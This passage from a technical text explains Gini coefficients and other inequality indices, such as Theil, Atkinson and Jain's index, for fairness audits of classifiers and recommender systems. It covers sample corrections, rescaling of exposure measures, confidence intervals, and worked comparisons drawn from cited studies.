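Economists disagree about whether this is a fault. Sethi (2023), in *Notes on the Gini Coefficient*, explains that each version satisfies a principle that the other lacks. The uncorrected Gini doesn't change when identical populations merge, and the corrected one has the same range whatever the population size. Ray (2023), in *Notes on "Notes on the Gini Coefficient"*, points out that no index can have both properties and also satisfy the transfer principle. When one of two people has everything, the index is at its maximum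 for two people. Copying them gives four people, two of whom share everything equally, and the index must not change. But if one of the two rich people then gives everything to the other, the index must rise, so its maximum is higher for four people than for two.

Ray prefers the uncorrected version. The corrected version rates a society of a million in which two people share all the income as less unequal than a society of two in which one person has it all, which he finds absurd. He also argues that an index should not reach its maximum just because a small population leaves no room for more inequality.

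Bowles and Carlin (2023), in *Axioms and Intuitions about Societal Inequality*, defend the corrected Gini by arguing that inequality is a relationship between people, so a measure of it shouldn't compare anyone with themselves. If half of a society holds all the wealth in equal shares, the corrected Gini equals the share of random meetings that are between a rich and a poor person. That share is 100% with two people, two thirds with four and three fifths with six, so on their view the inequality people experience does fall as the society grows. Subramanian (2010), in *Variable Populations and Inequality-Sensitive Ethical Judgments*, also warns that invariance to copying can conflict with other plausible requirements.

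In fairness audits, the choice between the corrected and uncorrected Gini matters when the coefficient is calculated over a handful of demographic groups or clients. Suppose one group has an error rate of 0.10 and another 0.02, and an auditor splits each into halves with the same rates. The uncorrected Gini stays at 0.333, while the corrected one falls from 0.667 to 0.444, although nobody's treatment has changed. The uncorrected version is therefore better suited to comparing audits that use different numbers of groups. If the values are a small random sample from a larger population, such as ten clients out of several thousand, the corrected version is the better estimate of the population's Gini.

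### Which formula is in use?

Software and papers differ on whether they apply this correction, often without stating it. FedGA divides by n − 1 without describing it as a correction. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, explicitly apply the correction to the error rates of eight demographic groups. One of their aims was a measure with recognisable end points, and without the correction its maximum would have been 0.875.

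The documentation for *holisticai.bias.metrics.gini_index*, a function in Holistic AI's fairness library, gives a range from 0 to 1 but no formula. In its example, ten users each receive two of four items as recommendations, and the function returns 0.1333. The uncorrected Gini of four whole-number counts that add up to 20 is always a multiple of 1/80, so it cannot round to 0.1333. The corrected Gini of the counts 4, 4, 6 and 6 does round to 0.1333, so the function evidently applies the correction.

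The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition systems and publishes a Gini coefficient for each. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* defines it as "the mean absolute difference across all groups, divided by the mean", which omits the usual factor of one half. The wording may be shorthand for the usual formula, but a reader who follows it literally gets twice the usual value. The next table shows the value under each definition for two groups with error rates of 0.10 and 0.02.

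| Definition | Value | Maximum for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| All n² pairs, divided by twice the mean | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| n(n − 1) pairs, divided by twice the mean (FedGA, Howard and colleagues) | 0.667 | 1 |
| All n² pairs, divided by the mean (NIST's wording, self-comparisons included) | 0.667 | 1 |
| n(n − 1) pairs, divided by the mean (NIST's wording, self-comparisons left out) | 1.333 | 2 |

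A published Gini coefficient is hard to interpret unless the paper states the quantity measured, whether higher values are better, what zero means, the number of values and the exact formula. The paper should also say how it treats zeros and negative values. For values that belong to groups, Howard and colleagues also recommend reporting the grouping variables and group sizes, because merging groups can hide differences.

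### Recommendation lists

A recommender system shows each user a short list from a large catalogue. An item's exposure is the attention it gets from its places in those lists, and the simplest measure is the number of lists it appears in. Researchers often take the Gini of exposure over all items to check whether a few popular ones crowd out the rest. In this setting, the Gini may be unable to reach either end of its scale.

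Suppose 10 users each see 5 items from a catalogue of 200, which makes 50 places. The most equal arrangement gives 50 items one place each and leaves 150 with none. Each item's exposure is then 0 or 1, so the Gini is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. The most unequal arrangement shows the same 5 items to everyone, which gives a Gini of 1 − 5/200 = 0.975. Exposure can't be more concentrated than that because a list can't contain an item twice. Every possible set of lists therefore has a Gini between 0.75 and 0.975. A Gini of 0.78 is close to the best that any system could achieve here, even though it would seem very unequal on a scale from 0 to 1.

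Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, worked out the limits in general. With m users, k places per user and n items, let r be the remainder when km is divided by n. Then

G_min = r(n − r) / (kmn)  and  G_max = 1 − k/n

The minimum does not fall steadily as users join. With 40 users in the example, there are 200 places, exactly one per item, so the minimum is 0. With 50 users, even the most equal allocation gives 50 items one more place than the others, and the minimum rises to 0.15.

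Their repair puts the Gini on a scale between the two limits:

G_rescaled = (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min)

For the system with 10 users, a Gini of 0.78 becomes 0.13. The rescaling can't change the order of two systems that have the same users, items and list length, but it can when these differ. If the system with 50 users has a Gini of 0.40, it looks fairer than the smaller one on the original scale but less fair after rescaling, when its value is 0.30.

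Ray's objection to letting an index depend on what is feasible also applies here. A rescaled value of 0 for the small system would mean that the designer could not have spread exposure more evenly, even though 150 of the 200 items would still get none. The rescaled Gini is better for judging an algorithm, but the original better describes what the items' creators get.

The Gini also depends on whether the calculation includes items that nobody saw, much as Gini's figures for wealth depended on whether he counted people without property. In the most equal arrangement for 10 users, the Gini is 0.75 over the whole catalogue but 0 over the 50 items that appear. Rampisela and colleagues find both methods in the literature.

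### Weighting places by rank

The rank-weighted Gini accounts for the extra attention that the top of a list gets. It gives the place at rank z a weight of 1/log₂(z + 1), which is 1 for the first place, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. An item's exposure is the sum of the weights of the places it occupies. In the example with 10 users, the limits become about 0.80 and 0.98.

The weighted value may be unable to reach 0 even when everyone sees every item. Rampisela and colleagues give an example with two users who each see all three items. The ordinary Gini is always 0, but the weighted one is 0.156 if both lists have the same order and at least 0.037 otherwise, because no pair of orders makes all three totals equal. They found no formula for the minimum when there are more places than items, so their rescaling treats it as 0 in that case, which makes the rescaled value slightly overstate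 unfairness.

### What the experiments found

Rampisela and colleagues tested seven recommenders on six data sets. Each recommender recommended ten items to each user. The next table gives some of their results for Lastfm, which has 1,859 users and 2,823 items. NDCG is a standard measure of how relevant the recommended items are, and higher is better.

| Recommender | NDCG | Gini | Rescaled Gini | Rank-weighted Gini |
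|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop (the most popular items for everyone) | 0.063 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| BPR | 0.223 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| MultiVAE | 0.219 | 0.781 | 0.775 | 0.794 |

MultiVAE spread exposure noticeably more evenly than BPR with almost no loss of relevance. The advantage was not general, since the gap almost disappeared on a set of film ratings (0.889 against 0.893). Rescaling barely changed any of these values, because each list had only ten places for thousands of items, and the total number of places across all lists was several times the number of items. Rampisela and colleagues expect larger changes in fields with small catalogues, such as insurance.

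Pop should have a rescaled value of exactly 1, but the test excluded items that each user already knew, so users' lists differed slightly. The formulas for the limits are only approximate when the system cannot recommend every item to every user.

Another experiment shows how unevenly the Gini responds to equal changes. It began with 1,000 users who all saw the same ten of 10,000 items. The researchers then replaced one place at a time in almost every list with items that nobody had seen yet, until each item appeared exactly once. In this set-up, the Gini is approximately 1 − P², where P is the share of places replaced. The first tenth of the replacements lowers it only from about 1.00 to 0.99, while the last tenth lowers it from 0.19 to 0. A system that starts out very concentrated can therefore improve considerably before its Gini falls much.

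Rampisela (2025) finds the same problem more widely in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study. Researchers have proposed and used many fairness measures for recommenders without knowing which recommendations would produce the best or worst score.

### Sampling error and confidence intervals

A Gini computed from a test set is an estimate, and another set of people would give a different value. If the people are a random sample, the standard error takes only a few steps. For each person i, compute aᵢ, the average absolute difference between their benefit and everyone's, and then

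zᵢ = (aᵢ − G·xᵢ) / μ

The standard error is the standard deviation of the zᵢ divided by √n, and in large samples the Gini plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Suppose a bank approves 400 of 1,000 applicants, so the Gini is 0.60. Then z is 0 for everyone approved and 1 for everyone refused, its standard deviation is 0.49, and the standard error is 0.015. The interval runs from 0.57 to 0.63, which is also the interval for the refusal rate, because the Gini equals the refusal rate here.

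The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval for the Gini by resampling instead of using a formula. The analyst draws n people from the sample at random, with replacement, computes their Gini, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models tested on the same people, the analyst computes both Ginis in each draw and records the difference, because the models' separate intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly more equal.

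Small test groups push up the Gini of group error rates. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% for each of two groups, and an auditor tests 100 people from each. The measured rates will differ by chance, and their uncorrected Gini will average about 0.13. With 10,000 people per group, the average is about 0.01. The small-sample correction raises the Gini further, because it adjusts for the number of groups, not the number of people in them.

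If the groups are the only ones of interest, the auditor should resample people within each group and keep the set of groups fixed. This estimates the Gini's spread but doesn't remove its upward bias. The auditor can check the result by shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing the Gini each time. If the observed value is typical of the shuffled ones, the data give no good evidence of a difference between the groups.

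The bootstrap can fail completely for recommendation lists. In the example with 10 users and 200 items, the Gini is 0.75 if the lists never overlap. Drawing 10 users with replacement almost always picks someone twice, and repeating that person's items raises the Gini above 0.75, so the bootstrap interval excludes 0.75. Running the system on several new sets of 10 users and reporting the spread avoids this problem. If the lists cover every user and the question is only how exposure was shared among items that day, there is no sampling error to estimate.

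## How the Gini compares with other inequality indices

Suppose two models each serve four people. The first gives them benefits of 1, 5, 5 and 5, leaving one person far behind, and the second gives 3, 3, 3 and 7, putting one person far ahead. Both models have a mean benefit of 4, and in both, three pairs of people differ by 4 and the other three pairs don't differ at all, so the Gini is 0.1875 for each. Economists have other indices that score the two models differently, but which model scores as more unequal depends on the index.

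### What economists ask of an index

Economists judge an inequality index by the axioms it satisfies, and Speicher and colleagues adopted four of these axioms for the benefits that algorithms distribute. Anonymity means that the index stays the same when people swap benefits. Population invariance means that it stays the same when the whole population is copied. The transfer principle requires the index to fall when a better-off person transfers some benefit to a worse-off person and their order doesn't change. The fourth axiom requires the index to be 0 when everyone has the same benefit.

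The Gini meets all four. It adds up the differences between all pairs, so it doesn't depend on who has which benefit. Copying a population k times multiplies both the sum of differences and n² by k², so the k² factors cancel. If all benefits are equal, every difference is 0, and so is the Gini.

To see that the Gini satisfies the transfer principle, suppose a better-off person gives an amount δ to a worse-off one and still has at least as much as the recipient. The gap between them shrinks by 2δ. Anyone above both or below both is now δ closer to one and δ further from the other, so their total distance to the pair stays the same. For anyone in between, that total can't grow. The sum of all differences therefore falls while the mean stays the same, so the Gini falls.

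In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, Dalton (1920) set out the principles of transfers and population invariance and tested the measures of his day against them. Gini's mean difference and the standard deviation passed. The average deviation from the mean failed because it ignores transfers between people on the same side of the mean. Dalton pointed out that the measure would not change if the state paid for old-age pensions by taxing people just below the average income, or for millionaires' comforts by taxing people just above it.

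Most economists now also expect scale invariance, but Dalton rejected it. He defined inequality by the welfare that a society loses through unequal incomes, so by his definition a 10% rise in everyone's income reduces inequality. None of the measures he tested falls when all incomes rise by the same percentage. Scale invariance is practical for model outputs because benefits often have no natural unit, and the result would otherwise depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

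Not everyone accepts the transfer principle either. *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) gives the example of a transfer from the richest person to the next richest. This lowers the Gini, but some people would not call it equalising, because it moves the top two, as a pair, further from everyone else.

### The main alternatives

The generalised entropy indices compare each person's benefit with the mean instead of with other people's benefits:

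GE(α) = Σᵢ [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1))

The analyst chooses α. Lower values make the index more sensitive to people at the bottom, and higher values to people at the top. At α = 2, the index equals half the squared coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Speicher and colleagues used this version in their experiments. The family is attractive partly because an analyst can split total inequality exactly into a part between groups and a part within them.

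The formula would divide by zero at α = 1 and α = 0, but it approaches a definite value in each case. At α = 1 it becomes the Theil index, named after the economist Henri Theil:

T = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ)

At α = 0 it becomes the mean log deviation:

MLD = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(μ/xᵢ)

A person far behind the others affects the mean log deviation more than a person equally far ahead, because the logarithm of the mean divided by a benefit grows quickly as the benefit approaches zero. For the benefits 1, 5, 5 and 5, the person behind contributes ln 4 = 1.386 and each of the others contributes −0.223, so the average is 0.179. For 3, 3, 3 and 7, the person ahead contributes −0.560 and each of the others contributes 0.288, so the average is 0.076.

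The Atkinson index starts from a question about what is good overall. If everyone had the same benefit e, how large would e have to be for the result to be as good as the actual distribution? Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, called this the equally distributed equivalent. The index is the proportion by which it falls short of the mean:

A = 1 − e/μ,  where e = [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

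The parameter ε expresses how much someone dislikes inequality. At ε = 0, they care only about the total, and the index is always 0. At ε = 1, e is the geometric mean, which is 3.34 for 1, 5, 5 and 5. The index is then 0.164, so a person with this aversion would accept 16.4% less total benefit if it were shared equally. For 3, 3, 3 and 7, the geometric mean is 3.71 and the index is 0.073.

The Hoover index is the share of the total that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal. In both populations that is 3 of 16 units, or 0.1875. It is half of a measure that Dalton rejected, the average absolute deviation from the mean divided by the mean, so it also fails the transfer principle. For example, if benefits are 1, 3, 6 and 6 and the second person gives one unit to the first, the Hoover index stays at 0.25, while the Gini falls from 0.28 to 0.25.

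Top shares are simpler still. The best-off quarter has 5 of 16 units (31%) in one population and 7 of 16 (44%) in the other, so 3, 3, 3 and 7 is more unequal by this measure. A top share also violates the transfer principle, because it doesn't depend on how the remaining people divide the rest.

Network engineers have an index of their own. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*, proposed

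J = (Σᵢ xᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ xᵢ²)

Unlike the Gini, Jain's index (J) is higher when an allocation is fairer. It is 1 when all n users get the same amount and 1/n when one user gets everything. Jain, Chiu and Hawe wanted a bounded index because people can read it as a percentage. If $20 is split equally among ten of 100 people, J is 0.10, and they call the scheme 10% fair. They considered powers other than 2 in the formula, but only the square makes J equal the share of people who receive something when those people all receive the same amount. J equals 1/(1 + 2·GE(2)), where GE(2) is half the squared coefficient of variation, so the two measures always agree on which of two distributions is more equal.

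| Index | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 7 | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.188 | 0.188 | Tie |
| Hoover | 0.188 | 0.188 | Tie |
| Half the squared coefficient of variation, GE(2) | 0.094 | 0.094 | Tie |
| Jain (higher is fairer) | 0.842 | 0.842 | Tie |
| Theil, GE(1) | 0.123 | 0.083 | 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| Mean log deviation, GE(0) | 0.179 | 0.076 | 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.164 | 0.073 | 1, 5, 5, 5 |
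| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| GE(3) | 0.078 | 0.109 | 3, 3, 3, 7 |
| Share of the top quarter | 0.313 | 0.438 | 3, 3, 3, 7 |

The ties all occur because the two populations are mirror images about their mean. Subtracting each benefit in one from 8 gives the other. This reflection preserves the sizes of the differences between people and of their deviations from the mean, so an index that uses only those sizes doesn't distinguish people who are behind from people who are ahead.

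If anyone has a benefit of 0, the indices most sensitive to the bottom of the distribution take the same value however the other benefits are distributed: the mean log deviation is infinite, and the Atkinson index is 1 for any ε of 1 or more. In the ten-person example, both C1 and C2 wrongly refuse someone, which counts as a benefit of 0, so these indices can't distinguish between them. The Theil index can, because x ln x approaches 0 as x does. It gives 0.28 for C1 and 0.42 for C2.

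Using another index does not help with yes-or-no benefits either. If a share p of applicants get a loan, the Gini and the Hoover index are both 1 − p, the Theil index is ln(1/p), GE(2) is (1/p − 1)/2 and Jain's index is p, so each depends only on the acceptance rate. Any index with anonymity, population invariance and scale invariance has the same limitation, because under those properties two such distributions can differ only in p.

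### What a small transfer does

The differences between indices become clearer when one person gives a small amount to another. If the person in position j gives δ to the person in position i below them, and nobody's position changes, the Gini falls by

2δ(j − i) / (n²μ)

When one person gives a small amount to someone with a lower benefit, the fall in the Gini depends on how many positions separate them, not on how far apart their benefits are. The next table compares this fall with the falls in three other indices for four people with benefits of 1, 2, 6 and 15. In each case, one person gives 0.1 to the person just below them. The formulas hold for very small transfers, while the numbers are the exact falls for the 0.1 transfers, in thousandths.

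| Index | Fall for a small transfer | From 2 to 1 | From 6 to 2 | From 15 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 2δ(j − i)/(n²μ) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GE(2) | δ(xⱼ − xᵢ)/(nμ²) | 0.6 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Theil | δ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)/(nμ) | 2.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Mean log deviation | δ(1/xᵢ − 1/xⱼ)/n | 11.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 |

The effect of a transfer on GE(2) depends on the absolute gap in benefit, so the transfer from 15 has the largest effect. For the Theil index, the effect depends on the ratio between the two benefits. For the mean log deviation, it depends on the gap between their reciprocals, which is largest near the bottom. All three transfers change the Gini by the same amount because each is between neighbours in the ranking.

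Economists often say that the Gini is especially sensitive to the middle of the distribution, a view that goes back to Atkinson's 1970 paper. Gastwirth disputes this in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes in the middle...?*. A transfer from the richest person to the poorest spans the most ranks, so it lowers the Gini more than any transfer of the same size to or from someone in the middle.

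The two claims are compatible because they hold different things fixed. A transfer of a given size between two people a fixed number of positions apart changes the Gini by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking. If their incomes are instead a fixed amount apart, the transfer has the most effect around the middle, where incomes are most densely packed and more people lie between them. Gastwirth is right that this effect doesn't make the Gini a measure of the middle class.

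The Gini weights a transfer between two people by the number of ranks between them, while GE(2) weights it by the difference in their values. This can matter a great deal for model outputs, which often bunch together. Suppose a speech recogniser's accuracy ranges from 0.10 to 0.90 for its 100 worst-served users and from 0.90 to 0.92 for the other 900. Shifting a tiny amount of accuracy from the best-served user to someone at 0.90 crosses about 900 ranks, while shifting the same amount from someone at 0.90 to the user at 0.10 crosses only about 100. The first shift therefore lowers the Gini about nine times as much as the second, even though the users involved are 0.02 apart instead of 0.80. The second shift lowers GE(2) 40 times as much as the first.

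Gastwirth also shows how the Gini changes when one person gets slightly more and nobody gets less. In a large population, the Gini falls if that person is below percentile 50 + 50G and rises if they are above it. This threshold is the 65th percentile when the Gini is 0.30 and the 75th when it is 0.50. Jain and colleagues prove a similar result for their index, with the threshold at a benefit of Σx²/Σx. For benefits of 1, 5, 5 and 5, the threshold is 4.75, so a small gain for anyone with 5 makes the distribution less fair by their index. A model can therefore score worse on either index after an improvement that harms nobody.

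The Gini also changes little when someone who has almost nothing loses most of it. If four people's benefits are 0.1, 5, 5 and 5, the Gini is 0.243. Lowering the 0.1 to 0.01 raises the Gini only to 0.249, but it raises the mean log deviation from 0.70 to 1.27. The large rise is appropriate if 0.01 means that a service has become useless to someone, but if it reflects noise in measuring one person's benefit, that noise dominates the mean log deviation.

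### When Lorenz curves cross

The choice of index often makes no difference to the ranking. If one population's Lorenz curve lies above another's at some points and below it at none, the higher curve "Lorenz-dominates" the lower one. Every scale-invariant index that obeys the four axioms then ranks the population with the higher curve as less unequal. This is because, once the two populations are adjusted to the same size and mean, a series of transfers from better-off to worse-off people can turn the more unequal one into the other, and each transfer lowers every such index.

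For example, the bottom 30% of people hold 10% of the total benefit under C1 and nothing under C2, and the bottom 70% hold 50% under C1 and 40% under C2. C1's Lorenz curve is never below C2's, so the Gini, the Theil index and Jain's index all necessarily rank C1 as less unequal. Reporting that several indices agree in such a case adds no independent evidence, because they could not have disagreed.

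The curves for the two four-person populations do cross.

| Share of the total held by | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 6% | 19% |
| Bottom half | 38% | 38% |
| Bottom three quarters | 69% | 56% |

No series of equalising transfers can turn a population with 1, 5, 5 and 5 units into one with 3, 3, 3 and 7, or the reverse. Starting from the first, someone with 5 can give 2 units to the person with 1, which leaves 3, 3, 5 and 5. One of the remaining people with 5 must then give 2 units to the other, which increases inequality. Which population is more unequal overall depends on how much weight is given to the greater equality at the bottom relative to the greater inequality higher up.

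The two steps cancel exactly on the Gini, which falls from 0.1875 to 0.125 and then returns to 0.1875. The mean log deviation falls from 0.179 to 0.032 and then rises only to 0.076. GE(3) falls from 0.078 to 0.031 and then rises to 0.109. All three indices obey the axioms, so the axioms don't determine which index is right, and a person has to decide whether it is worse for someone to be far behind or far ahead.

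We can rank some of these cases if we also assume that a transfer between two people a fixed distance apart matters more the lower down they are. Atkinson (2008), in *More on the measurement of inequality*, written in 1973, used this assumption to compare distributions whose curves cross, through third-order stochastic dominance. If two distributions have the same mean and their curves cross once, everyone who accepts the assumption will prefer the one that is better at the bottom, provided that its variance is no larger. The two four-person populations have the same variance, so on this assumption 1, 5, 5 and 5 is the more unequal. The Theil index, the mean log deviation and every Atkinson index with ε above 0 satisfy the assumption, but the Gini does not.

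Countries with the same Gini can also have different income distributions. In World Bank data for 2015, Greece and Thailand both had a Gini of 0.360. In Greece, the richest tenth of the population had 13.8 times the income of the poorest tenth, compared with 8.9 times in Thailand. Someone worried about the extremes would call Greece more unequal. Since the Ginis are equal, Thailand must have had larger gaps elsewhere in the distribution.

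Quartz's *The main metric economists use to measure inequality is deeply flawed* makes the contrast more dramatic by adding Britain, which had the same Gini and a ratio of only 4.2. That comparison is unsafe because the British figure comes from a different database and seems too low to be the same kind of ratio. A Gini of 0.36 would be almost impossible if the richest tenth had only 4.2 times as much as the poorest tenth. The figure is probably the income of someone at the 90th percentile divided by that of someone at the 10th, which leaves out the extremes. The comparison between Greece and Thailand does not have this problem.

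### Atkinson's argument

Atkinson concluded from crossing Lorenz curves that every inequality index contains a judgement about what matters, even if whoever chose the index never thought about it. An index ranks every pair of distributions, including those whose curves cross, so it must weigh a gain at one point against a loss at another. He argued that economists should therefore make this judgement explicit, as a function that measures how good each distribution is, and derive the index from it. Dalton had proposed much the same in 1920, and according to Aaberge et al. (2017), Atkinson would have told readers that the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently developed similar ideas.

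Atkinson used a thought experiment about a leaky bucket to help people choose ε. Someone carries money from a richer person to a poorer one, some of it leaks out on the way, and people decide how much can leak before the transfer is no longer worthwhile. On the Atkinson index, for small amounts, the share that must arrive is (xᵢ/xⱼ)^ε, where xᵢ is the poorer person's income and xⱼ is the richer person's. Creedy gives the example of one person with twice as much as the other, where the largest acceptable leak is 50% at ε = 1 and 13% at ε = 0.2. The same formula gives 75% at ε = 2.

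The Gini also involves a value judgement. Creedy explains that it, too, compares the mean with an equally distributed equivalent, but one based on a sum that weights people by their position, with the largest weight for the person at the bottom. For four people and the version of the Gini in this section, the weights are 7, 5, 3 and 1. Benefits of 1, 5, 5 and 5 have a weighted average of (7 + 25 + 15 + 5)/16 = 3.25, which is 18.75% below the mean of 4. Benefits of 3, 3, 3 and 7 have the same mean and weighted average, so their Gini is the same.

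If four people receive benefits of 1, 2, 6 and 15, the Gini's weights make a small transfer from the top person to the bottom person worthwhile as long as at least one seventh of it arrives. This threshold stays the same if the bottom person has 0.01 instead of 1, because they are still last. Under the Atkinson index with ε = 1, the same change lowers the threshold from 1/15 to 1/1,500. Weighting people by rank alone, regardless of how much they benefit, seems hard to justify unless being behind others is itself the harm.

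Atkinson's data suggested that the choice of index has practical consequences. Among 50 pairs of countries whose Lorenz curves crossed, his index and the Gini ranked five pairs differently at ε = 1 and 17 at ε = 2. His index doesn't remove the difficulty, since nobody can prove which ε is correct, and Creedy stresses that it represents only one type of value judgement. But readers can see which ε was used and change it.

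One reply, similar to Gini's answer to Dalton, is that the Gini coefficient only describes how much amounts differ and needs no theory of welfare. This is consistent, but most fairness researchers want to use the coefficient to judge which model is fairer. If two models' Lorenz curves cross, a description alone can't show that the one with a Gini of 0.20 is fairer than the one with 0.25.

### The case for the Gini

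The main defence of the Gini is practical. Dalton slightly preferred it to the standard deviation, if he had to use one measure, because of its convenient link to the Lorenz curve. Dominic Webber of the UK's Office for National Statistics told Quartz that "people love a single number". He added that the Gini covers the whole distribution and that many countries publish it, which makes international comparisons quick.

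The World Bank now uses the Gini to count countries with high inequality, which it defines as a Gini above 0.40. *The World Bank's New Inequality Indicator* (Haddad, Mahler and colleagues, 2024) explains the choice by comparing five kinds of index. Ratios such as the income of the top 10% over that of the bottom 40% are easy to explain, but they fail the transfer principle. The Theil index and the mean log deviation satisfy it, but few people know them. The Gini is familiar and consistent with the Lorenz curve.

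Haddad and colleagues do not, however, rate the Gini as easy to explain. Their simplest interpretation is the average amount that one of two randomly chosen people would have to give the other to make them equal, as a share of the mean. For either of the four-person populations, that amount is 0.75 units, or 18.75% of the mean of 4. This interpretation is also useful for model outputs if the benefits have a unit that readers understand.

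The stronger argument in the World Bank's *The geography of high inequality* is that the choice of measure is "somewhat irrelevant", because the Gini's rank correlation with the other indices tested ranges from 0.968 to 0.999 across countries. That is reasonable for sorting 169 countries into high and low inequality, but indices can still disagree about two particular countries with similar Ginis, as Atkinson's comparisons show.

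The argument is even weaker for machine learning. National income distributions tend to have a similar shape, with most people towards the lower end and a long tail of high earners, so indices that emphasise different parts of the distribution still move together. Model outputs have no common shape. An accurate classifier may serve nearly everyone well and a few people very badly, while a recommender may give a few items most of the exposure. When an auditor compares models with such different patterns, the choice of index can easily change the result.

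The Gini, Hoover and Atkinson indices all stay between 0 and 1 for non-negative benefits, which is convenient. The Theil index can be as high as ln n and GE(2) as high as (n − 1)/2, where n is the population size, so their values are harder to interpret without knowing n.

These different ranges can mislead researchers who put indices side by side. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) computes a Gini of 0.5 and a Theil index of 0.432 for six households with wealth of 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100. It subtracts each index from 1 to get a fairness score and concludes that the distribution is somewhat fairer by the Theil index. But for six households the Gini can reach 0.83 and the Theil index 1.79, so the values are not on a common scale. If one household had everything, the Theil-based score would be −0.79, which is outside the paper's own 0-to-1 range for fairness scores. Researchers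 can legitimately compare how two indices rank the same set of models, but not the indices' values for one model.

Some economists prefer not to rely on a single index. Thomas Blanchet of the World Inequality Database told Quartz that the shares of three or four groups, such as the bottom 50%, the middle 40% and the top 10%, give a fairly comprehensive picture. Dalton also advised using several measures. The easiest way to follow this advice in a fairness audit is to publish the Gini with the shares of the worst-off and best-off tenths, or to plot the whole Lorenz curve. An auditor who wants a single number can choose an index that reflects a particular concern. An Atkinson index or the mean log deviation suits a concern about people whom a model fails badly, while GE(2) or a top share suits a concern about attention going to only a few. The auditor should choose before seeing the results,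 because when two models' Lorenz curves cross, it may be possible to find an index that favours either model.

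## Measuring disparity between individuals without group labels

To compare groups, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, and companies often lack that information. This is why Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, turned to inequality indices from economics. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, describe the obstacles to collecting group labels. In some settings, such as insurance and lending, it may be illegal to ask for people's race or gender. Elsewhere, collecting this information is expensive and raises privacy concerns. Software can guess a person's group from other data, but it may guess less accurately for some groups than for others, and people have not agreed to have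 their group guessed.

A Gini coefficient of benefits is calculated from each person's value, without group labels, and can show concentration that is lost in group averages. Suppose four authors in one group get 10 views each, while in another group one author gets 40 and the other three get none. Both groups average 10 views, so the gap between the group averages is 0, but the Gini coefficient across all eight authors is 0.56.

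Recommender systems are the main application, because they distribute exposure to authors and recommendations of varying quality to users. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, show how an average can obscure large differences between users. They tested three recommenders on 1,500 users, with a score that rewards relevant items near the top of the list. A system that recommends the most popular items to everyone had a mean score of 0.035 but a median of 0.000 to three decimal places, so at least half of the users scored zero or close to it, and the mean came from the rest. Even the recommender with the highest mean, 0.061, scored 0 for the worst-served tenth of users.

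The usual fairness tests have another difficulty besides their reliance on group labels. Ghosh and colleagues point out that dozens of models and hand-written rules may jointly decide whether a tweet appears in someone's feed, and a system built from individually fair models can still produce unfair results. Measuring inequality in people's outcomes avoids this problem. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes how LinkedIn does this in its A/B tests, which give different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users. The comparison includes how users respond to a change as well as what the algorithm does. Other researchers address inequality in the ranking itself by maximising a Gini welfare function of exposure, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

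### How unequal was attention on Twitter?

Lazovich and colleagues compared seven inequality indices, including the Gini and the share of the top 1%, in two case studies of Twitter. They measured how unequally engagement, such as impressions (views), likes or retweets, was distributed among Twitter authors. According to Lazovich's (2022) summary, the team judged the indices by their mathematical properties and by more subjective criteria, such as how easy they are to interpret.

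The first case study tested whether the indices could distinguish between distributions that the team knew to be unequal to different degrees, and they could. Types of engagement that take more effort were generally more concentrated. The top 1% of users got almost 80% of impressions and almost 90% of quote tweets, in which someone shares a tweet and adds their own comment.

The second case study looked for algorithms that might contribute to the concentration. It separated "in-network" impressions, which come from authors the reader follows, from "out-of-network" ones, which Twitter adds from other authors. The top 1% got about 77% of in-network impressions but close to 99% of those from some out-of-network sources. The difference in concentration was much larger among authors with few followers.

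These top shares also give a lower bound on the Gini. If the top 1% have a share s of the total, the Gini is at least s − 0.01. It equals s − 0.01 when amounts are equal within the top 1% and equal within the other 99%, and any inequality within either part raises it.

| Type of engagement | Share of the top 1% | Lowest possible Gini |
|---|---|---|
| In-network impressions | about 77% | 0.76 |
| All impressions | almost 80% | 0.79 |
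| Quote tweets | almost 90% | 0.89 |
| Impressions from some out-of-network sources | close to 99% | 0.98 |

All four Ginis must therefore lie in roughly the top quarter of the scale, where differences between them look small. Ghosh and colleagues cite the earlier study as evidence that the top 1% share is a useful measure for data as skewed as Twitter's. This share is also easier to explain than the Gini.

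However, the top share doesn't depend on how the other 99% of authors divide what remains. This matters on Twitter because Lazovich mentions research in which most users felt that few people, or nobody, saw their tweets. If a new algorithm moved views from moderately popular authors to authors with none, the Gini would fall but the top share would not change. A platform that wants to address this complaint should publish both measures, along with the percentage of authors who get almost no views.

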